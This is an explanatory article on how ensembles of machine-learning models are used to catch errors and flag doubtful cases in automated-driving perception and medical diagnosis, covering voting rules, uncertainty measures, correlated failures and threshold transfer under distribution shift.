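# Model ensembles for safety in automated driving and medical diagnosis: requirements and failures

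## What is a model ensemble, and how can it make a system safer?

A model ensemble is a group of machine-learning models, called members, that do the same task on the same case and whose outputs a system combines or compares. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than single models, and they can also make a system safer in two ways. First, the combined answer can still be right when one member is wrong. Second, wide disagreement between members can indicate that the answer is doubtful, so the system can slow down or hand the case to a person. Engineers have tried both uses in automated driving and medical diagnosis.

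Vehicle perception is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including where other cars are, whether a shape at the kerb is a pedestrian, and how far away it is. Deep neural networks interpret the readings, which come largely from cameras and from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network is a model with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on labelled examples. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems* that the number of possible inputs makes a formal proof of correct behaviour almost impossible, even for restricted versions of the task. Some mistakes therefore have to be caught while the vehicle is running.

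Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient, such as the probability that a skin mark is cancerous or a flag on a scan that should be read first. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, for instance, tests products that look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. A clinician usually makes the final decision and can often take a second look, whereas an automated vehicle at speed may have to act within a second or two, without a person to check the decision.

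Engineers in both fields use "redundancy" to mean having more than one way to do a task, so that one failure need not cause harm. Redundant systems can have quite different weaknesses. Four networks that read the same camera image give a vehicle several models but only one sensor, so mud on the lens spoils the input to all four. A camera and a lidar, each with its own network, give it two sensors. A radiologist can check a program's output, but that output may sway the radiologist. Engineers call each complete path from input to decision a channel, whether it is a model, a sensor with its model, or a human reader.

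### How the members come to differ

Identical copies of one model are useless as an ensemble because they give identical outputs. The most common way to make the members differ is to vary their training at random. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks of one design on the same full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different shuffled order of examples. They then averaged the networks' predicted probabilities, a method called a deep ensemble, and recommended five networks as a default. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, the top prediction was wrong 22.2% of the time with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten, so most of the improvement came with the first five.

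It is a little surprising that random starting points are enough to make the networks differ. The usual explanation, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) takes from work by Fort and colleagues, compares training to walking downhill in a landscape where height represents error. The landscape has many separate valleys, and networks that start in different places end in different valleys. These networks can fit the training examples about equally well and still behave differently on new inputs.

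Another method needs less computation because it gets its variety from a single trained network. It uses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step so that they don't rely too heavily on one another. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) gave dropout a statistical interpretation that lets a user estimate the network's uncertainty. In their method, called Monte Carlo dropout, the user leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats a wide spread of outputs as a sign of uncertainty. Every pass comes from the same valley of the loss landscape, so the outputs are highly correlated and tend to understate the uncertainty, particularly on inputs far from the training data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave pictures of letters to networks trained only on digits,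 Monte Carlo dropout still produced some highly confident answers, while deep ensembles produced far fewer.

Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, though they add that the advantage narrows once each network's own confidence figures are accurate. Memory and running time grow in proportion to the number of members, which Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, consider a serious drawback for a vehicle with limited hardware and tight deadlines. Letting members share weights to reduce these demands can defeat the purpose of an ensemble. In one such design, BatchEnsemble, the members behave almost identically, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the result as closer to a single model than to an ensemble.

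Designers can also vary the training data. In bagging, each member trains on a random resample of the dataset, which contains on average about 63% of the distinct examples. Bagging works well for some simpler models, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their networks worse. Designers can also mix network designs or give members different sensors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, used both approaches in a driving simulator, with different detection models and images from several cameras on one vehicle. Diversity means the differences that designers introduce to keep channels from failing on the same cases. Random starts provide rather little diversity, because the members of a deep ensemble still share their data, labels, design and input.

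### Combining the answers

An ensemble can produce a single answer by averaging its members' probabilities. If each member instead answers yes or no ("there is a pedestrian", "there is a bleed"), the system needs a rule for how many must say yes, and the choice of rule trades missed detections against false alarms. Two rates describe this trade-off: sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system detects, and specificity, the share of negative cases that it correctly reports as negative. Suppose three members each have a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent.

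| Rule | The system reports a finding when | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | at least one member reports it | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| Majority | at least two members report it | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| All | all three members report it | 72.9% | 99.9% |

The arithmetic extends the formulas for two medical tests in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou, 2025). If the tests have sensitivities s₁ and s₂ and specificities c₁ and c₂, the any rule has a sensitivity of s₁ + (1 − s₁)s₂ and a specificity of c₁c₂. The all rule has a sensitivity of s₁s₂ and a specificity of c₁ + (1 − c₁)c₂.

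The majority row improves both figures without a trade-off because the calculation treats the members' errors as independent. If the three members always erred together, each rule would give 90% and 90%, the same as one member alone. Böttcher and colleagues assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another, but they warn that real results may be correlated.

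*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold for a pair of tests even without the assumption. The any rule's false-alarm rate cannot exceed the sum of the two tests' false-alarm rates, and the all rule's sensitivity cannot fall below the sum of their sensitivities minus one. If each test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the any rule gives at most 20% false alarms and the all rule at least 80% sensitivity. Neither limit guarantees that combining the tests helps. If both tests miss the same patients but raise false alarms on different ones, the any rule is strictly worse than either test alone.

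In practice, a gain in sensitivity or specificity can bring a large loss in the other. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compares a program and one emergency physician reading the same chest X-rays, so its two channels are a model and a human. Counting a finding when either reported it gave a sensitivity of 90.0%, but specificity fell to 90.0%, from 97.0% for the program alone. Requiring both to report it raised specificity to 99.5% but cut sensitivity to 45.0%. These figures were calculated from separate readings. The study did not observe the physician working with the program, whose output might well have changed the physician's readings. The study favours weighing the errors unequally, since a missed collapsed lung is worse than an unnecessary second look. The balance is less obvious in driving, because braking hard for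 an object that is not there is also dangerous.

Each object detector draws its own boxes around what it finds, so before counting, the system groups boxes that have the same label and overlap enough. It then applies the rule to each group. With only two detectors, the meaning of "majority" depends on how the designer treats a tie. Under Nagao and Machida's definition, an object counts if half the detectors report it, which with two detectors is the any rule. *Evaluating object detector ensembles for improving the robustness of artifact detection* (2022), a study of video from inside the body, required both detectors to agree, which is the all rule.

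Nagao and Machida also put bounds on what any such rule can achieve. In an image with three objects, both detectors might find the first, only one might find the second, and neither might find the third. The worst rule would still keep the first object, and a perfect rule could recover the first two, but no rule could recover the object that both detectors missed.

### Measuring the doubt

The second safety use needs a number that is high when the model's answer is likely to be wrong. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, compare such a number to the diagnostic circuits that check for hardware faults while a machine is running. A fault is either present or absent, so the designer has to choose a threshold above which the system reacts, then measure how many faults the threshold catches and how many it misses. One possible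 reaction is referral, in which the system passes the doubtful case to a human or a safer fallback instead of acting on the model's answer.

The simplest candidate is the model's confidence score. It is useful to the extent that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right. Arnez and colleagues give the example that, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. Simple corrections can fix poor calibration, but they rely on sample data and may not hold under distribution shift, when the cases met in use differ from those used for training. Snow would be a shift for a vehicle trained in a dry climate, and a new brand of scanner might be one for a diagnostic program.

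A confidence figure also hides the reason for the doubt. Data uncertainty comes from the input itself: motion blur, sensor noise, two conditions that look alike on a scan. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more or better training data could remove it. (The literature calls them aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.) An ensemble offers a way to estimate the two separately, using entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes/no question with probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is

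H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when it is an even bet. Let M members give probabilities p₁ to p_M with average p̄. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members represents data uncertainty, and the remainder, their disagreement, represents model uncertainty. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes the disagreement as how much the predictions would change if one knew which model's weights were correct.

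Suppose four members estimate the probability that the road ahead is clear.

| Case | Members' outputs | Total | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (b) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| (c) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, and the road is not clear | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average is 0.5 in both (a) and (b), so a system that used only the average could not tell them apart. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a calibration method for ensembles, draws the same contrast between members that favour no answer and members that confidently disagree. Both cases should be referred, but they need different fixes. Case (a) suggests a poor view, which a cleaner lens or a second image might improve, while case (b) suggests a kind of scene for which the training data did not settle the answer.

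When the output is a quantity such as a distance, variance replaces entropy as the measure of uncertainty. If two members estimate a pedestrian's distance at 20 metres and two at 30, each with a variance of 4 square metres, the total variance is 4 + 25 = 29 square metres, of which 25 comes from disagreement between the members.

The split is less clean than the formula suggests. Gillis and Trappenberg report, as a known fault, that the disagreement term stays low when members differ but each is unsure. If two members give a probability of 0.7 and two give 0.3, for example, the term is only about 0.12 bits, although the two pairs favour opposite answers.

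Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, raises a more basic objection. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem in which the right answer depends on a hidden fact that the available data never reveal. During training, the true model uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but the ensembles' disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 because every network learned the same hedged answer. The outputs looked like case (a), yet one observation of the right kind would have removed much of the doubt. The problem is artificial, but the result is a reason not to treat zero disagreement as proof that the models have nothing left to learn. Young also shows that more data of the same kind need not reduce model uncertainty, so the kind of data can matter more than the amount.

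### When the members agree and are wrong

In case (c), every member is confident and wrong, and both uncertainty figures are close to zero. Nothing in the four outputs distinguishes this case from one in which the road is clear. The any rule does not help, because no member reports the obstacle. A referral threshold helps only if it is so strict that it refers nearly everything.

Something similar happened in the original deep-ensemble experiments. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to networks trained on digits, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. None of the networks had a category for letters, and training more of them would not have added one. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, explains more generally that disagreement is measured without comparing the new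 input to the training data. Disagreement therefore signals an unfamiliar input only if the members' predictions happen to differ. If the members' solutions are highly correlated, the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is low even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

Disagreement between models can stop indicating error under distribution shift, when a warning would be most valuable. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) examines five networks that predict how a scene will develop after an action. Their disagreement had a correlation of 0.678 with the size of the prediction error near the training data, but only 0.027, practically none, away from it. The networks were not driving or medical systems, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they are a reason to test disagreement on unfamiliar cases before relying on it there.

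Safety engineers knew about this problem long before neural networks. Redundancy lowers failure rates only "on condition of independence", in the words of Aravantinos and Schlicht. In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several channels fail at once. The cause may be smoke that obscures every camera's view, a labelling mistake in a dataset used to train every member, or a component that all the channels share. The safety value of an ensemble therefore depends on how often its members are wrong on the same cases, which can't be determined from their individual accuracy or their number.

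## How do automated vehicles use ensembles to detect doubtful perception?

The mistakes that an ensemble's members share depend partly on how designers connect a vehicle's sensors to its networks. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) lists six arrangements. Some fuse the sensors, combining their readings, or the results from them, into one description of the scene.

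| Arrangement | Redundant models | Redundant sensors |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one network | No | No |
| One sensor, several networks | Yes | No |
| Several sensors, one network that fuses them | No | Yes |
| Several sensors, several networks that each fuse all of them | Yes | Yes |
| Several sensors, one network for each, results fused afterwards | Yes, one per sensor | Yes |
| Several sensors, several networks for each, results fused afterwards | Yes, several per sensor | Yes |

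A single network that fuses data from every sensor may be able to rely on lidar when mud covers the camera, but a mistake in that network affects the whole description of the scene. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore say that engineers have to test it directly and as a whole, as they would a single network that uses one sensor. Using several networks might allow lighter testing of each one, but only if their errors have an extremely low correlation.

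### One frame, four detectors

Suppose four object detectors process a camera frame showing a car ahead in the rain. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) set out the steps for evaluating uncertainty with a deep ensemble of four lidar networks. The same steps work for a camera, with two-dimensional bounding boxes instead of three-dimensional ones.

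Each detector produces a list of boxes with a confidence score for each, and the system must first work out which boxes refer to the same car. It goes through the first detector's boxes, starting with the most confident. For each one, it takes the most-overlapping unused box from each of the other detectors. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Patel and Jung require an IoU of at least 0.5 for a match and count a detection only when at least three of the four detectors have matching boxes. The system then averages the matched boxes into one.

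Next it measures the doubt. Suppose three detectors find the car, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the fourth misses it. The three pairs of boxes have IoUs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Patel and Jung's two measures are then

doubt about position = 1 − average IoU = 1 − 0.7 = 0.3

doubt about existence = 1 − (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0)/4 = 0.4.

The fourth detector's miss raises the doubt about existence but has no effect on the doubt about position.

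Patel and Jung studied only cars. If a detector also has to distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, the system can apply the entropy formula for disagreement to the class probabilities of the matched boxes. In *Defensive Perception*, Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023) use Monte Carlo dropout to measure doubt about class in a camera network that labels every pixel as road, car, sky and so on. With five passes, a pixel scores 0 if all five give it the same label, 0.35 if they split four to one, and 0.45 if they split three to two. The doubt score for the frame is the average over all its pixels. This average can stay low even when a small patch of pixels, which might be a distant pedestrian, is very doubtful.

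The matching step can go wrong. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both performed poorly on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings with many crowded scenes. Boxes were difficult to group when objects stood close together. Both methods produced mostly overconfident estimates, and running more passes did not help.

The system compares its estimate of doubt with a threshold. In Patel and Jung's design, it discards any detection whose doubt exceeds the threshold before it reaches the motion planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed. This can prevent hard braking for an object that does not exist, but if the object is a real car, the planner receives no information about it. With a threshold of 0.35, the system in the example would keep the detection of the car if it used doubt about position, but discard it if it used doubt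 about existence.

A more cautious design keeps the doubtful object and changes how the vehicle drives. Vogt and colleagues suggest setting several thresholds on the doubt for the whole frame. As doubt rises, the system first issues a notification, then slows the vehicle, and finally puts it into a safe state. The vehicle could also leave more room around the doubtful object.

Like any rule for combining detectors, these measures cannot help with an object that every detector missed. A strict vote also removes objects that too few detectors found, and no setting of the threshold can recover them. In Patel and Jung's tests, the three-of-four rule left detections for 86% of the labelled cars in KITTI, another public collection, but for only 40% in nuScenes. The nuScenes count includes distant and hidden cars, and the networks had completed only about half of their usual training, so a production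 system should do better.

### Warning of a failure seconds ahead

Doubt is a useful warning only if it rises before something goes wrong. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested this in a driving simulator. Each ensemble member was a small network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle, and they measured doubt as the variance of the members' angles. They trained all the members on sunny driving, recorded the doubt on further sunny laps, and set the threshold so that normal driving should exceed it in about one in 1,000 windows of driving for the ensembles.

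They then looked for warnings before 265 failures, in which the vehicle left the track. Some failures happened in darkness, rain, snow or fog, and others in sunshine with deliberately flawed networks. The table averages the results over these conditions and over warnings one, two and three seconds before failure. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor, raises an alarm when a separate network cannot reconstruct the camera image well.

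| Monitor | Failures caught | Warnings that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

In the most extreme weather and darkness, only 42% of the five-network ensemble's warnings were correct, a weakness not visible in the averages. According to the paper's abstract, however, deep ensembles catch most failures "without any false alarms", even with few members. A fifty-network ensemble gave no false alarms in those conditions. Both ensembles gave early warning less reliably in milder rain, fog and snow, where they caught only 70% of failures three seconds ahead. At the simulator's speed of 30 miles per hour, a vehicle covers about 40 metres in that time.

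Grewal and colleagues measured warnings but didn't study what a vehicle should do after one, and they tested only lane-keeping with a single network design. Later work also supports the link between uncertainty and failure. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives into ten groups by their Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty. The vehicle crashed, left the road or failed to finish in 1% of the drives in the least uncertain group and 15% in the most uncertain. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also found an advantage for ensembles over dropout. It tested whether errors on recorded data, weighted by uncertainty, can predict how well a model drives. Replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation between these errors and driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80.

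An ensemble may not be the simplest way to get a warning, though. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared monitors for a single driving planner. One used the planner's internal state, while the other used only the vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned path. The simpler monitor had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.924, and the one with internal access had 0.868. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Neither monitor is an ensemble, so the comparison does not show how an ensemble would have done, but it suggests that a new ensemble monitor should have to outperform a simple one.

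### Widening the safety margin

Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows down behind other vehicles. It is a convenient test of whether a vehicle can respond to uncertain perception, because the natural response is to leave a larger gap. In *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024) used six networks, each with a different design, to estimate the gap from a pair of camera images. They trained the networks on 20,706 examples from the CARLA driving simulator, all with the same black car in front in clear midday weather. Each network produced a distance and a variance, and the system combined these into one distance estimate and one total variance.

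The controller plans three seconds ahead and updates its plan every half second. It tries to keep the gap above 15 metres with a chosen probability, which gives the condition

estimated gap ≥ 15 m + z × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted gap and z depends on the chosen probability. One second ahead, the controller accepts a 20% chance that the gap is too short, so z is 0.84. If σ is 5 metres, the vehicle aims for a gap of about 19 metres. Two seconds ahead it accepts a 40% chance, and z drops to 0.25.

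Three seconds ahead, the accepted chance is 60%, which makes z negative, so more uncertainty reduces the gap that the controller requires. The frequent updates probably limit the harm, since the stricter one-second condition applies again half a second later. The controller can also break any of these conditions, with a penalty, when no plan meets them all. The paper calls the result a "probabilistic safety guarantee", but the guarantee is weak with these settings.

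Li and colleagues ran 56 tests in which the car in front followed speeds recorded on German motorways. Each test began in an emergency, with a gap of 5 metres and the automated vehicle travelling 5 metres per second faster than the car ahead. The vehicle returned to a safe gap within four seconds. In a separate demonstration, the researchers replaced the black car in front with a red fire engine in heavy rain at sunset. The ensemble's variance grew, and the vehicle slowed to below its set speed. This is the desired behaviour, but the demonstration was a single run. The results also lack a comparison with a controller that ignored the uncertainty, so they do not show how much of the safety came from the ensemble.

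The method assumes that each network's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. If all six networks placed a small, distant-looking vehicle too far away, the estimated gap would be too large, but the variance could stay small.

Conformal prediction measures errors on examples that the networks did not train on, so it does not need to assume that the errors are normally distributed. In a common version, an engineer runs the ensemble on 99 such images with known distances and divides the size of each error by the ensemble's standard deviation for that image. Suppose the 90th smallest of these ratios is 2.1. For a new image with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the system gives a range of 2.1 × 3 = 6.3 metres on either side of its estimate. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the other 99, the range contains the true distance with a probability of at least 90%. This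 holds even if the ensemble's standard deviations are all too small, because the ratios are then larger.

Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, combined a deep ensemble with conformal prediction and a "tube" controller, which plans for a range of possible distances. In a simulator, the vehicle followed its set speed and kept a safe distance, including in unfamiliar scenarios. Conformal prediction does not guarantee success in those scenarios, because the calibration images no longer represent the images from the camera. The guarantee also applies only on average, so a 90% success rate overall could combine 95% on ordinary roads with a much lower rate in a rare kind of scene where all the networks make the same mistake.

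Reacting to uncertainty can also make driving worse. *Centaur* (2025) tested planners that switch to a fallback path when uncertainty is high. With every uncertainty measure tested, switching lowered the overall driving score, which counts progress and comfort as well as collisions. The more failures a measure caught, the lower the score, because the fallback paths were very conservative. Even the best measure identified only 62.8% of the scenes in which the planner failed outright. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a milder reaction. Its planner generates many candidate paths from one model, and a simple rule based on their spread raised the driving score by 1.7% in simulation. Neither planner is an ensemble of separately trained networks, but a vehicle with such an ensemble would face the same choice of how strongly to react.

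### Moving a threshold into rain

An engineer must choose the threshold using recorded data, which may not represent the conditions the vehicle later meets. In their central experiment, Patel and Jung tested the effect of such a mismatch. They set a limit on the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames, and chose a threshold that met the limit under one condition with 95% confidence. They then applied the same threshold under another condition.

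With a limit of 10%, thresholds set on near objects often failed on distant ones, and thresholds set in clear weather often failed in rain. In one transfer on nuScenes, the share of wrong detections rose from 9% in clear weather to 17% in rain. The ensemble separated right from wrong detections about equally well in both conditions, with an AUROC of 0.844 in clear weather and 0.856 in rain. The share rose because the detectors produced more wrong boxes in rain to begin with, and those boxes were distributed differently across the frames. Rainy and clear recordings also differ in location and traffic, so the rain itself may not be the cause.

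This result complicates much of the evidence for ensemble warnings, because researchers often report AUROC or a similar ranking score, and a good score does not show that a fixed threshold will work in new weather. With distance, the ranking itself got worse. On KITTI, the AUROC fell from 0.915 for near cars to 0.845 for far ones, while the share of boxes that were wrong before any filtering rose from 34% to 76%.

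Under a stricter limit of 1%, some thresholds met the limit after a change of condition, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections that had passed the vote. A system can make its accepted detections very reliable by accepting very few, but this is of little use to a planner that needs the positions of the other cars.

These failures come from tests that treated every frame as independent. Successive nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position, so thousands of them may contain far less evidence than the same number of independent frames. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 tests were conclusive. All five showed that the threshold met the 10% limit, and none were conclusive for limits of 1% or below.

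The arithmetic shows why. To show that an error rate is below a limit α, with a chance δ of being mistaken, a tester needs at least

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

independent recordings, even if none of them contains an error. For a limit of 1%, that means at least 299 recordings to choose the threshold with δ = 0.05, and another 368 to test it in the new condition with the stricter δ = 0.025 that Patel and Jung use there. The KITTI set they used has 45 drives and the nuScenes set has 150 scenes, of which only 24 are rainy daytime scenes. The 2026 evidence therefore does not establish that ensemble thresholds fail in rain at the strict limits that matter most for safety, but neither does it give an engineer grounds to assume that they hold.

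### Computing cost and delay

A camera in a vehicle might deliver 20 to 30 frames per second, which leaves 33 to 50 milliseconds to process each one. If one detector takes 20 milliseconds, five running one after another take 100. At 100 kilometres per hour, the vehicle travels about two metres in the extra 80 milliseconds. Running the detectors side by side avoids most of the delay but requires more hardware and power. Grewal and colleagues ran their ensemble members side by side on a desktop processor, and each network took up only about 4.7 megabytes, so their time of 2.5 milliseconds is little evidence of how fast an ensemble of large detectors would run in a car.

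Some designs get several predictions from one detector. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) does this for detectors based on the transformer, a common type of neural network. It performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout, and combining the two methods beat deep ensembles on certain measures with much less computation.

In *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, Meding, Bodin and colleagues run only one of several separately trained networks on each frame. With five networks, the first processes the first frame, the second processes the next, and so on, until the cycle restarts at the sixth frame. The system averages the networks' outputs over the sequence. Each frame takes the same amount of computation as it would with a single network, but the vehicle still has to store all five, probably with at least two in working memory at a time.

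The test used 11-image sequences of traffic signs on European roads, each covering about two-thirds of a second. Every method in the table averaged its outputs over each sequence.

| Method | Networks run per frame | Accuracy, all signs | Accuracy, rare signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 97.34% | 87.70% |
| Five networks spread over time | 1 | 97.60% | 89.53% |
| Full ensemble of five | 5 | 97.64% | 89.41% |

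Spreading the networks over time kept nearly all of the ensemble's advantage. But that advantage was small for common signs, and much of the benefit came from using several images. A single network with a single image reached 94.85%. The methods also had to recognise signs from outside the training categories, using a threshold on entropy. The single network classified 89.5% of signs correctly as familiar or unfamiliar, and both ensembles reached 91.9%. A simple recalibration of the single network's probabilities raised its figure to 91.6%.

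Running only one network per frame saves computation but delays the comparison between networks. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, only one network processes the first frame, so there is no second output to compare. At the 15 frames per second in this experiment, it would take about a quarter of a second for all five networks to process an image of the pedestrian. The scene also changes between frames, so two outputs may differ because something moved, not because the networks disagree. Vogt and colleagues had the same problem when they spread dropout passes over successive frames, and they conclude that the vehicle's speed and the camera's frame rate limit how many frames the system can combine. Traffic signs are an easy case in this respect because they do not move, and in Meding and colleagues' experiment human annotators had already located them.

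### What companies have published

Three of these studies have links to industry. Most of the researchers behind the traffic-sign study work at Zenseact, which develops software for automated driving. Vogt and colleagues work at ZF, a large supplier of vehicle parts, and an alliance between Ford and the University of Michigan helped fund the six-network cruise control. All three papers describe research, and none names a vehicle on sale that runs an ensemble. Nor do they give the number of members, the threshold or the reaction used in such a vehicle.

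The Zenseact paper comes closest to describing practice. It states that deep ensembles are not commonly used where computing power is limited, and gives automated driving as an example. This was one company's view in 2023, and faster hardware and methods that need less computation may have changed this since. Public statements about redundancy do not establish whether a vehicle uses ensembles, because they can refer to sensors instead of models. Mobileye, for example, argues for two separate perception channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar, but a vehicle could have both without running an ensemble in either.

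## How do diagnostic systems use ensembles to flag doubtful cases?

The computation that ensembles require is less of an obstacle in diagnosis than in driving. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, ran five networks one after another on a single graphics processor and needed about 45 milliseconds per image, a delay that would not matter in a clinic. It is harder to choose which cases to refer without overwhelming the clinicians who review them.

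### From better answers to referral

Early medical ensembles mainly combined their members to improve diagnosis, rather than using disagreement between them to decide which patients a doctor should see. Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, was a popular test because large sets of labelled photographs were available. On one public set of 1,200 photographs, the AUROC, which measures how well scores separate diseased eyes from healthy ones, was 0.989 for an ensemble by Antal and Hajdu and 0.936 for their best single method. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney and colleagues, 2020) describes a mammography system that also combined its members to improve diagnosis. It averaged the scores of three networks, which assessed single lesions, single breasts and the whole examination.

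Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, selected 100 networks from a larger pool to improve accuracy on retinal photographs, but the gain was marginal and did not hold on new images. They had more success referring doubtful cases, using Monte Carlo dropout on a single network to estimate its uncertainty.

Dropout remained the most common method for some years. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies and found that researchers rarely used their uncertainty estimates to build trust among clinicians or patients.

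### Referral curves

Suppose a program classifies 100 retinal photographs and gets 10 wrong, and a clinic can review 20 of them. If the clinic chose 20 at random, they would contain about two of the errors, so accuracy on the other 80 would stay at about 90%. If it chose the 20 the program was least certain about, and these contained six of the errors, accuracy on the other 80 would be 95%. A perfect measure of uncertainty would put all 10 errors among the 20 reviewed.

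Repeating this calculation for every possible number of referrals gives a referral curve, which shows the accuracy on the cases that the program keeps. A clinic can choose a target accuracy and use the curve to find how many cases its doctors must review, or start from the number they can review and find what accuracy to expect. When Leibig and colleagues referred the most uncertain 20% of their photographs, accuracy on the remainder was at least 90%, compared with about 87% after random referral.

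Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, tested whether such curves hold up in another country. They trained deep ensembles of three networks on American photographs, then evaluated them on other American photographs and on photographs from India, taken with different equipment.

| Photographs referred | US accuracy | US AUROC | India accuracy | India AUROC |
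|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 0.903 | 87.5% | 0.942 |
| 50% | 97.2% | 0.917 | 92.4% | 0.912 |
| 70% | 97.9% | 0.950 | 90.1% | 0.674 |

On the American photographs, referral worked as intended. On the Indian ones, accuracy rose and then fell back, while the AUROC dropped sharply to 0.674. Random referral would have left it at about 0.94, so selecting by uncertainty left the program with photographs that it was much worse at sorting into healthy and diseased. The 0.674 figure varied considerably between repeated runs, but most of the other methods in the study also declined. A hospital that checked only the AUROC before referral would have had no warning, because that value was higher for the Indian photographs than for the American ones.

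Not every distribution shift has this effect. In another test, Band and colleagues trained the networks without any severe cases and tested them only on severe cases. Accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred.

The results also give only modest support for ensembles in particular. When half the American photographs were referred, a single ordinary network reached 95.9%, the deep ensemble 97.2% and a single network with Monte Carlo dropout 97.4%. Dropout did much worse than ensembles in Grewal and colleagues' driving simulator, so the better method seems to depend on the task.

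### Fixed thresholds on new images

A referral curve is computed by ranking a whole batch of cases, but patients arrive one at a time, so a working system needs a fixed threshold. A threshold chosen on one group of patients may not suit another, just as a vehicle's threshold chosen in clear weather may not suit rain.

Sadib and colleagues studied this problem using a deep ensemble of five networks and ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, lumps that are usually harmless but sometimes cancerous. The system first measures disagreement with the entropy formula and sends any image that scores above a threshold to a radiologist. For the remaining images, it uses the average probability of cancer. It recommends a needle biopsy if the probability is high, suggests that no biopsy is needed if it is low, and sends anything in between to the radiologist.

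They set the thresholds on one public collection of 5,000 images and applied them unchanged to 614 images from another.

| Result | Original collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a radiologist | 31% | 63% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60% | 36% |
| No biopsy suggested | 9% | 1% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were cancer | 95% | 62% |
| Cancers with no biopsy suggested | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 |

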